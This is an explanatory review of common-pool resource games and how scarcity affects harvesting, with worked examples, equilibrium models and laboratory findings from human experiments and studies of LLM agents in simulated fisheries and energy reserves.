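# Scarcity and cooperation over shared resources: evidence from human experiments and from LLM agents

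## What is a common-pool resource game, and what do scarcity and cooperation mean in it?

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Examples include fisheries, forests, grazing ranges, irrigation systems and groundwater basins (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992, *Covenants with and without a Sword*). Experiments provide mixed evidence on whether people share such a resource less cooperatively when it is scarce (Lindahl, Schill and Jarungrattanapong, 2021, *The role of resource dependency for sharing increasingly scarce resources*). A newer question is whether agents built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to scarcity as people do, and whether they should.

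The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the underlying problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues explain in *The Drama of the Commons* that the resource lasts if all users hold back, but a user who holds back while the others do not gives up a share of the resource and still sees it collapse. They add that the argument assumes purely self-interested users who cannot talk, build trust or bind one another to an agreement. Games let researchers vary those assumptions one at a time. Each player decides how much to take, or harvest, from a shared pool, which is the amount of the resource available at a given moment. In experiments with people, the experimenter usually pays the players according to the result.

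### The investment game, the request game and the dynamic version

In the investment game, each player divides an endowment between a private activity with a fixed return and the common resource, where the return per unit falls as the group's total investment in it rises. Overharvesting therefore reduces the group's earnings a little more with every unit. EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, describes one version in which eight players each divide 25 tokens between two markets, one of which is the common resource.

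In a smaller, invented version, four people have ten working hours each. An hour on shore pays 5. An hour on the lake pays 45 minus the total hours all four spend there, since more fishing makes the fish harder to catch. Hours on the lake represent harvest.

Suppose each person fishes for 5 hours. The total is 20 hours, an hour on the lake pays 25, and everyone earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 25 = 150. This is the social optimum, the set of harvests with the highest total payoff. But it is not stable, because one person can earn more by fishing longer. If one person fishes all ten hours, an hour on the lake pays only 20. That person earns 200, a gain of 50, while the other three drop to 125 each, and the group's total falls by 25.

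The others have the same reason to add hours. If all four fish for 8 hours, an hour on the lake pays 13 and each person earns 114. If only one person switches to 7 or 9 hours, that person earns 113. Everyone fishing for 8 hours is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a point where no player gains by changing only their own choice. Each person earns 36 less there than at the social optimum. Cooperation in this setting mostly means restraint, or harvesting less than self-interest alone would dictate. Someone who fishes for 6 hours shows some restraint compared with the equilibrium, but less than the group needs to reach its best outcome. According to EconPort, individual decisions in the experiments by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker did not follow the symmetric equilibrium.

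The request game has no such gradual decline. Each player asks for some amount, and if the requests together fit within the pool, everyone receives what they asked for. If the total is too high, everyone suffers. Mantilla (2018), in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, a survey of 33 experimental studies, writes one version of the payoff to player $i$, who requests $x_i$ from a pool of size $S$ when the group's requests total $X$, as

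$$\pi_i = x_i \ \text{ if } X \leq S, \qquad \pi_i = x_i\, e^{-k(X-S)} \ \text{ if } X > S.$$

The larger $k$ is, the harsher the penalty. In the limit, everyone gets nothing as soon as the group asks for one unit too many.

With a pool of 60 and four players, requests of 15 each form a Nash equilibrium under that harsh rule, because a player who asks for 14 gets less and one who asks for 16 gets nothing. Requests of 30, 10, 10 and 10 are also an equilibrium. Any division that exactly uses up the pool is both an equilibrium and a social optimum, so self-interest and group interest don't clash as they do in the lake example. Mantilla therefore treats the request game as a coordination problem, in which players have to settle on a division without being sure what the others will request. They can also get stuck, because if all four request the full 60, no single player can rescue the group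 by asking for less. So a group that overshoots may be greedy, or its members may have guessed wrongly about each other, and a researcher can't tell which from the total alone.

Either game can run for many rounds with a fresh pool each time. In the dynamic version the pool carries over, and today's harvest sets tomorrow's pool. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, uses a simulated fishery in which whatever the group leaves in the lake doubles before the next round, up to a ceiling:

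$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C_{t+1},\ 2\max[0,\ S_t - H_t]\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the pool at the start of round $t$, $H_t$ the group's total harvest and $C_{t+1}$ the ceiling in the next round. From a full lake of 100, a group can take 50 every round for ever. That is the sustainable yield, the largest total harvest that regrowth can replace each round. If the group takes 60 instead, the remaining 40 doubles to 80, a second harvest of 60 leaves 20, and in the third round the lake holds only 40.

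Other designs use logistic growth. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a shared electricity reserve that regrows by $rS(1 - S/K)$ per round, where $S$ is its level, $K$ its capacity and $r$ the regrowth rate. Regrowth is close to zero when the reserve is nearly empty or nearly full, and peaks at $rK/4$ when it is half full. By contrast, a lake under Rehm's doubling rule that begins a round half full can sustain only half the usual harvest, so whether a half-full pool is a sign of trouble depends on the growth rule.

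In the dynamic version, players must also choose between fish now and fish later, as even a sole owner would, so a group may empty its pool out of impatience as well as selfishness.

### Kinds of scarcity

The simplest way to make a resource scarce is to give the group a smaller pool. Another is to keep the pool the same size and slow its regrowth, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did. Their reserve could always hold 60 kilowatt-hours at full health, and the combined demand on it stayed at 11 per round, but the regrowth rate fell from 0.917 to 0.611 across conditions, which lowered peak regrowth from 13.75 kilowatt-hours per round to 9.17. They measure scarcity as the ratio of demand to peak regrowth, which runs from 0.8 in their abundant condition to 1.2 in their harshest. Slow regrowth is harder for players to notice than a small pool, because it shows only in how much comes back after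 a harvest. Lindahl and colleagues told fishers in Thailand that the fish in their game now reproduced more slowly, but not whether the change was moderate or severe. A group that understood the growth rule could work that out after one round.

It also matters whether a pool shrinks during the game or is small from the start. People who face a sudden cut remember having more and may keep habits from that time, unlike a group that has only ever had a small pool. In *Exogenous degradation in the commons* (Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas, 2015), a field experiment in rural Colombia, everyone played ten rounds with the same pool before the experimenters reduced it, mildly or strongly, and in some cases later restored it.

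All of these are imposed scarcity, which nature or the experimenter sets. Self-inflicted scarcity comes from the group's own earlier harvests. The two are hard to separate in a dynamic game, because a group with slow regrowth that keeps harvesting as before soon has a small pool too. By the late rounds, the groups with small pools are also disproportionately those that harvested heavily early on, so if they continue to harvest heavily, the small pool may not be the reason.

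How much players take when a resource is short may depend on what they think caused the shortage. Mantilla recounts an experiment by Rutte and colleagues (1987) in which every participant was fifth in line out of six to request a share of a pool. Some participants learned that the fourth player, who was fictitious, had known the size of the pool, and others learned that this player had not. When the fourth player had not known, the shortage or surplus looked like an accident of the environment, and participants split what remained evenly with the sixth player. When the fourth player had known, participants were more generous if plenty remained and more selfish if little did.

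Scarcity can also mean years of living with a shortage, which experimenters cannot randomly assign. They have to compare communities that already differ in scarcity, and those communities may also differ in wealth, customs or local rules. Dependence on the resource is a related but separate variable that affects how much a shortage harms people. Lindahl and colleagues recruited from five fishing communities where most fishers live only from the sea and five where they can also earn money in plantations, tourism, aquaculture or fish processing.

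The most severe kind of scarcity is a yield below what the users need to survive. In Rehm's fishery, each of the five agents needs 7 units per round, or 35 in total. An agent that cannot cover its need from its harvest or savings leaves the game permanently. In the easiest setting the sustainable yield is 50. In the next it declines to 32.5, and the agents can just survive if they save during the early, better rounds. In the hardest it declines to 28. Sharing this equally would give each agent 5.6 units and eliminate everyone once their savings ran out, although 28 units would be exactly enough for four agents. Need in that setting is 1.25 times the yield, close to the ratio of 1.2 in the harshest condition of *Draining the Energy Commons*. But the agents there could switch off part of their consumption or fall back on the public grid, so the ratio of demand to yield is by itself a poor guide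 to how much a user loses by holding back.

### Measures of cooperation

Whether a group became less cooperative can depend entirely on what the researcher measures. In another invented case, four users share a pool that regrows after each harvest by 50 percent of what they leave, up to its original size. They take 20 each from a pool of 120, and 13 each from a pool of 60.

| | Pool of 120 | Pool of 60 |
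|---|---|---|
| Harvest per head | 20 | 13 |
| Total harvest | 80 | 52 |
| Share of the pool harvested | 67% | 87% |
| Sustainable yield | 40 | 20 |
| Harvest relative to sustainable yield | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| Pool at the start of the next round | 60 | 12 |

The sustainable yield is a third of the pool in both cases. For example, if users take 40 from a pool of 120, the remaining 80 grows back to 120. Users with the small pool seem more careful when measured by harvest per head, since they take 35 percent less. But they are more reckless relative to the size of their pool, because they take a larger share of it and harvest more relative to its sustainable yield. Harvest per head is a reasonable measure of whether people react to a smaller pool at all, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the resource will last.

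Measuring restraint in the strict sense also requires knowing what a purely selfish player would take from each pool. In a final round, with no future to protect, four selfish users who took all they could would get 30 each from the large pool and 15 each from the small one. The users in the table each take 10 less than that from the large pool, but only 2 less from the small one. Over many rounds, the selfish benchmark is harder to calculate because a selfish player also has reasons to preserve the pool.

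Studies of LLM agents add further measures. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the paper that introduced the GovSim simulation, reports several, on the view that no single number can describe such a game. They include survival time (how long the pool stays above a collapse threshold), survival rate (the proportion of runs that last the full twelve rounds) and over-usage (the percentage of harvest decisions above the sustainable level). The pool collapses when it falls to a level at which the game ends or regrowth stops.

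The names of outcome measures can mislead. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) defines efficiency as the total harvest divided by the best sustainable harvest, so an efficiency above 1 in a round means the group overharvested. The groups in the table would score 2.0 and 2.6. The same paper counts a run as over when the first agent starves, even if the pool is healthy, so a group whose members harvest too little can score as badly as one that depletes the resource. Rehm's main measure requires that the fishery last all twelve rounds and that nobody starve, but a member whom the others have voted out does not count as starved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a "reserve gap", the average proportion by which the reserve falls short of its most productive level at the end of each round. This measure can show a slow decline that recording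 only survival would miss.

Most of these numbers describe what happened to the resource. A harsher environment can worsen them even if no player does anything differently.

### Changed behaviour and unchanged behaviour

Suppose the four users always take 10 each. From a pool of 120 they take 40, the remaining 80 grows back to 120, and they can continue indefinitely. From a pool of 60 they also take 40, but the remaining 20 grows only to 30, which is less than they need for the second round. Survival time falls from unlimited to one full round even though the users behave the same way, so a researcher who looked only at survival time would wrongly conclude that scarcity had destroyed cooperation.

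"Scarcity reduces cooperation" can mean that people become less restrained when there is less to share, or that the same behaviour does more damage to a smaller pool. Lindahl and colleagues allow for both when they write that fishers can amplify a decline by fishing harder or by simply continuing at the same level. The remedy depends on which is happening, because people who have started to take more in the expectation that others will do the same need some reason to trust each other, while people who have kept an old habit may only need to know the new sustainable yield.

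"Unchanged" can mean a fixed amount or a fixed share. The users in the table each took a sixth of the large pool. The same share of the small pool would have been 10, but they each took 13. They cut back, but proportionally less than the pool had shrunk, so one row of the table makes them look cautious and another makes them look greedy.

Researchers need data on individual decisions to separate the two claims, because totals at the end of a game don't distinguish between them. The cleanest comparison is in the first round after an imposed change, before the groups' own harvests make their pools diverge. In later rounds, researchers have to compare how much players take at each pool level and check whether that relation has changed.

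### LLM agents and survival simulations

An LLM agent is a large language model that receives observations, a goal and a set of possible actions, and acts over many rounds. A surrounding program tracks the state of the game. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the program showed each agent its own electricity surplus, demand and battery charge, and the level, condition and expected inflow of the shared reserve. The agent replied with four quantities (how much to store, contribute, request and switch off) and a short justification. The program then updated the reserve and began the next round. All four players in a run were copies of the same model, a setup called self-play.

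The text that the program gives agents strongly affects whether they can distinguish the kinds of scarcity above. These agents saw the current state of the reserve but no history of individual contributions and withdrawals. Unlike the participants in the experiment by Rutte and colleagues, they could not have told a neighbour's overharvesting from bad luck.

In a survival simulation, an agent that runs out of a resource leaves the simulated world. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 by 30 grid where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and the program removed any agent with no energy left. The prompt contained no instruction to survive. Agents could gather energy, give it to others, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. Rehm's fishery is both a common-pool resource game and a survival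 simulation. The grid world differs from both the lake and the request game because its agents can harm each other directly, without touching a common pool. A high rate of attacks is therefore evidence about aggression under scarcity, not about restraint in harvesting.

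## How should purely self-interested players respond to scarcity?

When a resource becomes scarce, a player who cares only about their own payoff may harvest a larger, smaller or unchanged share of the pool, depending on what has become scarce. Economists have solved several simple games of this kind, and the solutions give the amount players would harvest if they were influenced only by incentives and not by fear, fairness or habit.

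### A smaller pool

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled the players as countries that fish the same waters. If the pool is $x$ and the players together harvest $H$, the next pool is $(x-H)^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, in units where an unfished pool settles at 1. Leaving 1 percent more fish makes the next pool about $a$ percent larger. Each player's payoff is the logarithm of their harvest, so a 1 percent change matters equally whether the harvest is large or small. Players discount future payoffs by a factor $b$ per round, so with $b = 0.9$, a payoff next round counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now.

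To find the equilibrium, consider what extra fish are worth to someone who always takes the same share. A pool that is 1 percent larger allows a harvest 1 percent larger now, $a$ percent larger next round, $a^2$ percent larger in the round after that, and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to $1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = 1/(1-ab)$. Today's harvest accounts for 1 of that total, and later rounds for the remaining $ab/(1-ab)$. So if the other players leave an amount $y$, the player chooses a harvest $c$ to maximise

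$$\log c + \frac{ab}{1-ab}\,\log(y - c),$$

and the best choice is $c = (1-ab)\,y$. A sole owner, who has the whole pool to themselves, takes the fraction $1-ab$ of it. In a group of $n$, each player does the same with whatever the others leave. If everyone takes a share $w$ of the pool, the others leave $1-(n-1)w$ of it, so $w = (1-ab)\,(1-(n-1)w)$, which gives

$$w = \frac{1-ab}{n-(n-1)ab}.$$

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) reaches the same formula by a longer route.

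With $ab = 0.5$, a sole owner takes 50 percent of the pool, which is also the social optimum for a group. Four self-interested players take 20 percent each, or 80 percent together. Because the formula does not include the size of the pool, $x$, they take 80 percent whether the pool is large or small.

Suppose $a$ is 5/9, $b$ is 0.9, and the unfished lake holds 1,000 tonnes. At the social optimum, the stock settles at about 420 tonnes and yields 210 tonnes per round. With four self-interested players, it settles at 134 tonnes and yields 107, so they take a larger share of the stock each round but catch about half as much. If a disease then kills half the stock, each player's harvest drops from 27 tonnes to 13. The players are still following the same rule, though someone who saw only the catches might think they had become more careful. The stock then recovers to 91, 108 and 119 tonnes over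 the next three rounds.

The players overharvest because when one of them leaves fish behind, the next pool is larger and the others take their usual share of the increase. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, showed that two players reach the social optimum if each commits at the start to a complete schedule of harvests and cannot revise it after seeing the pool. With $ab = 0.5$, they take 25 percent each, compared with 33 percent when they respond to the pool. A rival with a fixed schedule does not take more when a player saves fish, so the player keeps the full benefit of saving. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishers to submit binding plans and penalise those who depart from them. They also warn that such schedules lose many of their good properties when regrowth is uncertain. A sudden cut to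 the pool would cause the same problem, because players committed to fixed amounts would take a larger share of what remained.

*Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) extends the comparison to a resource spread over several linked sites and again finds a tragedy of the commons. The exact independence from pool size holds less generally, because it depends on logarithmic payoffs. It disappears in the games below where players need a minimum harvest or risk losing the resource altogether.

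### Patience and the number of users

The same formula shows how strongly the harvest depends on how much players value the future. The table gives the share of the pool that the whole group takes each round.

| $ab$ | Sole owner (social optimum) | Two players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 31% |

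Impatience leads even a sole owner to harvest more, so more trust among group members would not prevent that increase. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players would sustain the electricity reserve in their study at a discount factor of 0.95, but would deplete it if they valued later service less.

Laboratory games are too short for ordinary impatience to matter much, so some experimenters create a substitute for it. In *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018), the software could end the game after any round with a set probability. A 10 percent chance of ending works, in theory, like a discount factor of 0.9, while a known final round works like a discount factor of zero.

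Scarcity can also shorten players' time horizons. A fisher who doubts they will still be in business next season has less reason to leave fish in the water, even if they are as patient about money as before. In the model, this doubt lowers $b$, which raises the harvest share.

### Slower regrowth

Under Levhari and Mirman's growth rule, the pool never collapses because regrowth is very strong when few fish remain. Amir and Nannerup also consider proportional growth, where whatever the players leave multiplies by a constant $g$. With logarithmic payoffs, a lower $g$ reduces future payoffs by the same amount however much the players harvest now, so it gives them no reason to change their harvest. Each player takes the share given by the earlier formula with $a = 1$.

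Four players with $b = 0.9$ then together take about 31 percent of the pool and leave 69 percent. If $g$ is 1.5, the pool grows by about 4 percent per round. If $g$ falls to 1.3, the pool shrinks by 10 percent per round and eventually disappears. A sole owner would take 10 percent, and the pool would grow at either value of $g$. The pool starts to shrink when $g$ drops below about 1.44 with four such players, but only below about 1.11 with a sole owner.

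In other models, slower regrowth also changes what players choose. In *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) studied a game in which each round's pool depends on the previous round's harvest, and the pool stops regrowing if it falls below a certain level. When the regrowth rate is high enough, individual and group interests do not conflict, and self-interested players preserve the resource indefinitely. At lower rates, they deplete it.

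A two-round game shows why such a threshold can exist. Four players each try to maximize their total harvest, value fish equally in both rounds, and evenly split whatever is in the pool in the second. Each fish a player leaves in the first round becomes $g$ fish in the second, and that player gets a quarter of them. If $g$ is 5, the player gets 1.25 fish by leaving one, so leaving it is better even though the other three players get most of the gain. If $g$ is 3, the player gets only 0.75 and does better to take the fish in the first round, although the group as a whole would gain by waiting. A sole owner would take everything in the first round only if $g$ were below 1.

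A fall in $g$ from 5 to 3 therefore makes the same player switch from conserving to grabbing. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's laboratory tests, groups preserved the resource only when regrowth was favourable, and some failed even then, so incentives were only part of the explanation.

Surve and Espinola-Arredondo found a more gradual effect in a model of firms whose harvesting damages the quality of the resource. When the firms can spend money on limiting that damage, they harvest more in the first period if the resource regrows more slowly, which is the opposite of what a manager would want.

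### A need that the yield has to cover

In all these models, a player who catches half as much is worse off but keeps playing. The incentives change if a low harvest eliminates the player. Suppose four users each need 10 units per round, cannot store anything, and drop out permanently if they get less. The pool starts at its maximum of 120 units. If it regrows by 71, 50 or 33 percent per round, the sustainable yield is 50, 40 or 30 units per round.

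| Sustainable yield | Equal share | Users it can support | If all four take 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | Four, with 10 units to spare | The pool refills every round |
| 40 | 10 | Four, with nothing to spare | The pool refills exactly |
| 30 | 7.5 | Three | The pool cannot feed all four in round five |

A yield of 50 leaves room for some selfishness. One user could take 20 every round, and the other three could still take 10 each indefinitely.

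At 40, everyone can survive only if nobody ever takes more than 10. If one user takes one extra unit in the first round and all four take 10 after that, the shortfall grows by half each round because the missing fish would have reproduced. It grows from 1.5 units in round two to about 58 in round eleven. In round twelve the pool holds 33.5 units, which is too few to feed everyone. The users can't repair the damage early on by taking less, because each already needs their whole share.

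With a sustainable yield of 30 units, restraint cannot keep all four users alive. An equal split gives each user 7.5 units, which is as fatal as getting nothing. The group can keep at most three members alive indefinitely, and only if one goes without in the first round. If all four eat once, the pool regrows to 107 units and its sustainable yield falls below 27, enough for only two.

A user who puts survival first will not volunteer to leave. The lake holds 120 units, and taking 10 guarantees at least one more round, while taking less means leaving now. All four users reason this way and take 10 each, so the pool falls from 120 to 107, 89, 65 and then 34. Three of them can eat in the fifth round, and nobody can in the sixth. Self-interest eliminates the whole group, although the lake could have supported three people forever. Only a sacrifice or an exclusion could have prevented this. Rehm's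 hardest fishery has the same arithmetic, although the agents there have savings and can vote a member out.

Each user harvested 10 in every round, so the group's share of the shrinking pool rose from 33 percent in the first round to 61 percent in the fourth. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery, the share would have stayed constant. The rise here comes entirely from a fixed need, although it looks like growing greed.

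### The threat of losing everything

In the cases so far, scarcity has either not changed self-interested players' choices or made things worse. But it can also give them a reason to conserve, if overharvesting would destroy the resource. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) gives the example of a freshwater reservoir near the sea. Rain refills it every year, but if the users pump too much, salt water gets in and ruins it permanently.

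Suppose four users share a reservoir that holds 100 units. It refills completely after each round if they take no more than 40 in total, but yields nothing from then on if they take more. Payoffs equal harvests, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking 10 units per round forever has a present value of $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. A user who empties the reservoir while the other three take 10 each gets 70 once and then nothing. Conserving is worth more, so everyone taking 10 is a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't depend on generosity or on users punishing each other, because anyone who overharvests loses their own future harvests. Taking 10 is not restraint in the strict sense, because it is already in each user's own interest.

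If the safe amount falls from 40 to 20, each user's share is 5, worth 50 over the long run, while emptying the reservoir brings 85, so conserving is no longer an equilibrium. With these numbers, conserving stops being an equilibrium when the safe amount falls below about 31. Impatience has the same effect. If the safe amount is 40 but the discount factor is 0.8, a continuing share of 10 is worth only 50, so a user does better by emptying the reservoir for 70.

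Even when conserving is an equilibrium, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone empties the reservoir at once. A user who expects the others to do that gains nothing by holding back. Diekert proves that both equilibria can exist when players know where the threshold is, but the theory does not predict which one a group will reach. He cites an experiment by Bochet and colleagues (2013) in which participants playing a related game with an uncertain limit failed to coordinate on the cautious outcome. He adds that it is unclear whether they could talk to each other.

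Real users often don't know the threshold, only that what they have taken so far has done no harm. In Diekert's main model, taking more reveals whether the new level is safe, but not how close it is to the limit. Moving up in small steps therefore has no advantage, so players test the limit either once, in the first round, or never. Those who test it usually go further than is good for the group, because each keeps their own extra harvest while everyone bears the risk. Players also gamble more when the amount they know to be safe is small, because they have less to lose.

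The response also depends on whether the players can influence the danger. Diekert reviews a model by Sakamoto (2014) in which the risk depends on how players use the resource, and the threat can make them more cautious. In a model by Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2013), the resource may become less productive whatever the players do. The prospect of poorer regrowth gives everyone a motive to save but also intensifies the competition between them, so its effect is ambiguous.

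Players who remember what others did can create their own threats. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added such threats to Levhari and Mirman's fishery. Two players agree on a lower harvest, and if either breaks the agreement, both return to overharvesting for good. According to Amir and Nannerup's account of the result, whether this threat can sustain the social optimum depends on $a$ and $b$ but, again, not on the pool size, so a smaller pool makes the agreement neither easier nor harder to keep.

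De Luca and colleagues found that scarcity can destroy such an agreement before the shortage arrives. In their model, the pool regrows too slowly to last even if both players hold back, so shortage is certain. Either player can also force a split of the pool into two private stocks, which destroys part of it. The loss is smaller when the pool is smaller, so at some point a player will force the split. After that, players can no longer punish each other by overharvesting a common pool. In the round before the split, they therefore have no threat to keep each other in line. The same is then true one round earlier, and so on back to the start. Because rational players can foresee the shortage, they overharvest while the pool is still large. In an experiment with 116 students, players cooperated less in the early rounds when splitting the pool destroyed little of it than when it destroyed 60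 percent.

The same selfish player can therefore look cautious in one scarcity experiment and reckless in another. Halving the pool in Levhari and Mirman's fishery halves the player's harvest. Halving the safe amount in the reservoir, from 40 to 20, raises the player's harvest from 10 to 25, as all four users rush to empty the pool. Lowering $g$ under proportional growth leaves the share taken unchanged, even if the pool starts to shrink towards zero. A researcher has to work out what a player without fear, greed or solidarity would have done in the same game before attributing a change in harvest to any of them.

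## What happens in the laboratory when the pool shrinks or regrows slowly?

In controlled experiments, most of them with students, people generally take less from a smaller pool, but often not by enough to make it last longer. Groups usually manage a pool worse when it regrows slowly. Several of these results reverse when the same behaviour is measured differently.

### Smaller pools

Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987), in *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment*, tested 72 people in the experiment described earlier, in which each participant was fifth in a line of six. According to Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, the first four players, who were fictitious, took a total of 20 Dutch guilders from a pool of either 25 or 35, leaving 5 or 15 for the participant and the last player. Half the participants could hold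 the earlier players responsible for the amount left, while to the other half it looked like luck.

Participants took more guilders when 15 remained than when 5 did. This was almost inevitable, since someone who always takes half of what remains takes 7.50 in one case and 2.50 in the other. The smaller harvest therefore doesn't show that people left a larger share for the next person. The difference between scarcity and abundance was smaller among participants who held the group responsible for the amount left. They took more when little remained, and less when much remained, than participants who attributed the amount to luck.

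Kopelman and colleagues discuss this alongside a field study by Talarowski (1982) of the Californian drought of 1976–77. People who kept within their water allocation tended to think the drought was natural, while those who exceeded it tended to blame other people. Heavy users may have adopted a belief that excused them. Rutte and colleagues chose the cause for each participant, so in their experiment the belief came before the behaviour. But each participant made only one decision, and nobody could save anything for a later round.

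Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2007), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, ran a longer game with 96 students at the Public University of Navarra in Spain. Groups of four started with a pool of 2,400, 1,200 or 600 points, with eight groups at each level, and played up to 20 rounds without talking. In each round, every player divided 20 points between harvesting and an alternative. Each point put into harvesting earned the player 2 points and removed 3 from the pool, while each point put into the alternative earned 1 and added 0.75. The game ended if the pool reached zero. Otherwise, the four players shared whatever remained after round 20.

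Moving one point into harvesting therefore earns a player 1 extra point and leaves the pool 3.75 points smaller. If the pool survives to the end, the player loses a quarter of those 3.75 points, or about 0.94, for a net gain of only 0.06. The other three players lose 2.81 between them. The group does best if nobody harvests.

A harvest of 4 points each keeps the pool constant at any size, because growth in this game depends on how much the players hold back, not on how much is left. A small pool therefore regrows as fast as a large one and differs only in leaving less room for overharvesting.

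| | Pool of 2,400 | Pool of 1,200 | Pool of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest per player that keeps the pool constant | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest average harvest that lasts 20 rounds | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Round in which the pool runs out if everyone harvests 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Groups that reached round 20 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Average harvests stayed close to the figures in the second row. Players with smaller pools harvested significantly less, but the difference disappeared when Osés-Eraso and colleagues divided each harvest by the highest sustainable harvest. In every condition, half the groups lost their pool.

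The caution with small pools seems to be real restraint, at least at the start. In the first two rounds, a purely selfish player would harvest all 20 points in all three conditions, so a lower selfish benchmark doesn't explain the lower harvests from small pools. Players with the smallest pool also came closest to the constant-pool harvest of 4. But they were no better than anyone else at making the resource last, because they had less to spare.

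After a pool collapsed, the researchers filled in the missing rounds with that group's earlier average, so the late-round averages include groups that had nothing left to harvest. Half of the groups overshot the sustainable limit, so an average near that limit doesn't mean that each group aimed for it.

The pools also became scarcer during play, and the evidence on this is harder to interpret. Osés-Eraso and colleagues divided the pool by the number of rounds left, so pools of 2,400, 1,200 and 600 points started at 120, 60 and 30 points per round. When this figure was between 20 and 30, players whose pool had started at 2,400 points were harvesting an average of 14 points each per round, compared with 7.7 for those who started with 1,200 and 6.9 for those who started with 600. All of these pools could have sustained a harvest of between 5 and 6 points per player per round until the end. The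 researchers conclude that people cut back less if they started with plenty.

Another explanation is that the comparison sets some of the heaviest harvesters from one condition against fairly ordinary groups from another. A group that starts with 2,400 points and harvests 12 per member each round always has 120 points per remaining round, so only a group that harvests more than that can fall to 20 or 30. A group that starts with 600 points has 30 per remaining round before anyone has made a decision.

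A regression that compares each player's harvests across rounds avoids part of this problem. In the groups with the smallest pools, players harvested about 0.14 points less when the pool held 10 fewer points per remaining round. They would have had to harvest 0.67 points less to keep pace with the shortage. In the groups that had started with 2,400 points, the response was close to zero.

Players also reacted to whether the pool was rising or falling. After a round in which it fell by 100 points, they harvested roughly 1 to 4 points more than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. After it rose, they tended to harvest less. Players could infer from a falling pool that others were harvesting heavily, so they may have been responding to each other more than to the shortage. In this game, self-inflicted scarcity seems to have made players slightly more careful when the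 pool was low but less careful when they saw it falling.

*Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment* (Chapman, 2017), an undergraduate project, found a similar persistence among 64 participants in groups of four. Each group had a pool of 32 laboratory dollars. If each member harvested 4, the pool recovered fully, but if each harvested 5, the next round started with only 27. The lowest-earning groups overharvested more persistently than the others, though this is partly circular because overharvesting lowers earnings.

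A narrative review of 123 experiments from 1980 to 2021 includes three that bear on how people respond to a smaller pool. It treats the Navarra study as the only one in which a smaller pool made people more cautious, and the other two, both with farmers in rural Colombia, as evidence that scarcity speeds up harvesting. The review's conclusion that fewer fish "generally" caused a rush therefore rests on two experiments. Those two differ from the Navarra study in their participants and in their design, because the same Colombian groups played with both large and small pools.

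This kind of vote counting gives no effect sizes and weights a study with 24 groups the same as one with thousands of participants. A result of "no effect" may only mean that the sample was too small. The reviewers also acknowledge that the best harvest for the group changes with the size of the pool, so a lower harvest isn't always an improvement. The Navarra students count as cautious because they harvested less, but if the measure were survival, they would count as showing no effect. The experiment by Blanco and colleagues counts as a vote for faster harvesting, although only the severe reduction produced that result.

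The count also leaves out relevant experiments, and with so few studies, adding one or two is enough to remove the majority. Adding Rutte and colleagues would make the count two against two if the harvest is measured in guilders. Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004) found no correlation between pool size and players' decisions, but the review includes their experiment only under regrowth.

### Slower regrowth

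The review counts three experiments on regrowth and reports that in all of them people cooperated more when the pool regrew faster. But the experiments used quite different measures.

Pavitt and colleagues (2005) compared pools that grew between rounds by 20 or 50 percent of what the players had left, up to a fixed maximum. The sustainable yield is about a sixth of a full pool at the slower rate and a third at the faster one. Groups with faster regrowth earned more relative to this yield, and their members' harvests were more equal.

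Dividing earnings by the sustainable yield adjusts for the advantage of a richer resource, but the same habits can still produce different relative earnings. Suppose a group always tries to take 30 units from a pool that holds at most 100. With 50 percent regrowth, the pool refills every time, and the group earns 90 percent of the sustainable yield indefinitely. With 20 percent regrowth, the same group empties the pool in the fifth round, after harvesting 134 units in total. A group that took the sustainable 16.7 units per round would pass that total in the ninth round and could keep harvesting. In a long game, the group that tries to take 30 units would therefore have much lower relative earnings under slow regrowth, even though its members were no greedier. The more equal harvests are better evidence that players behaved differently, but a group can also share equally while it overharvests.

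Fischer and colleagues tested this more cleanly. In their game, successive groups acted as generations, and each inherited a pool whose size depended on what the previous group had left. The pool grew by 25 or 85 percent between generations, or refilled completely. Within a generation, the selfish harvest and the most profitable harvest for the group were the same in every condition. Participants' harvests always lay between the two, and were closer to the group's optimum when regrowth was faster. Because neither benchmark changed, slow regrowth must have made participants less restrained.

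It did so where restraint was most needed. With 25 percent growth, the pool shrank from one generation to the next even if everyone harvested the amount best for their own generation, so preserving it required people to take even less for the benefit of strangers. People who must later live on what they leave in the pool have an additional reason to save, so they may react differently.

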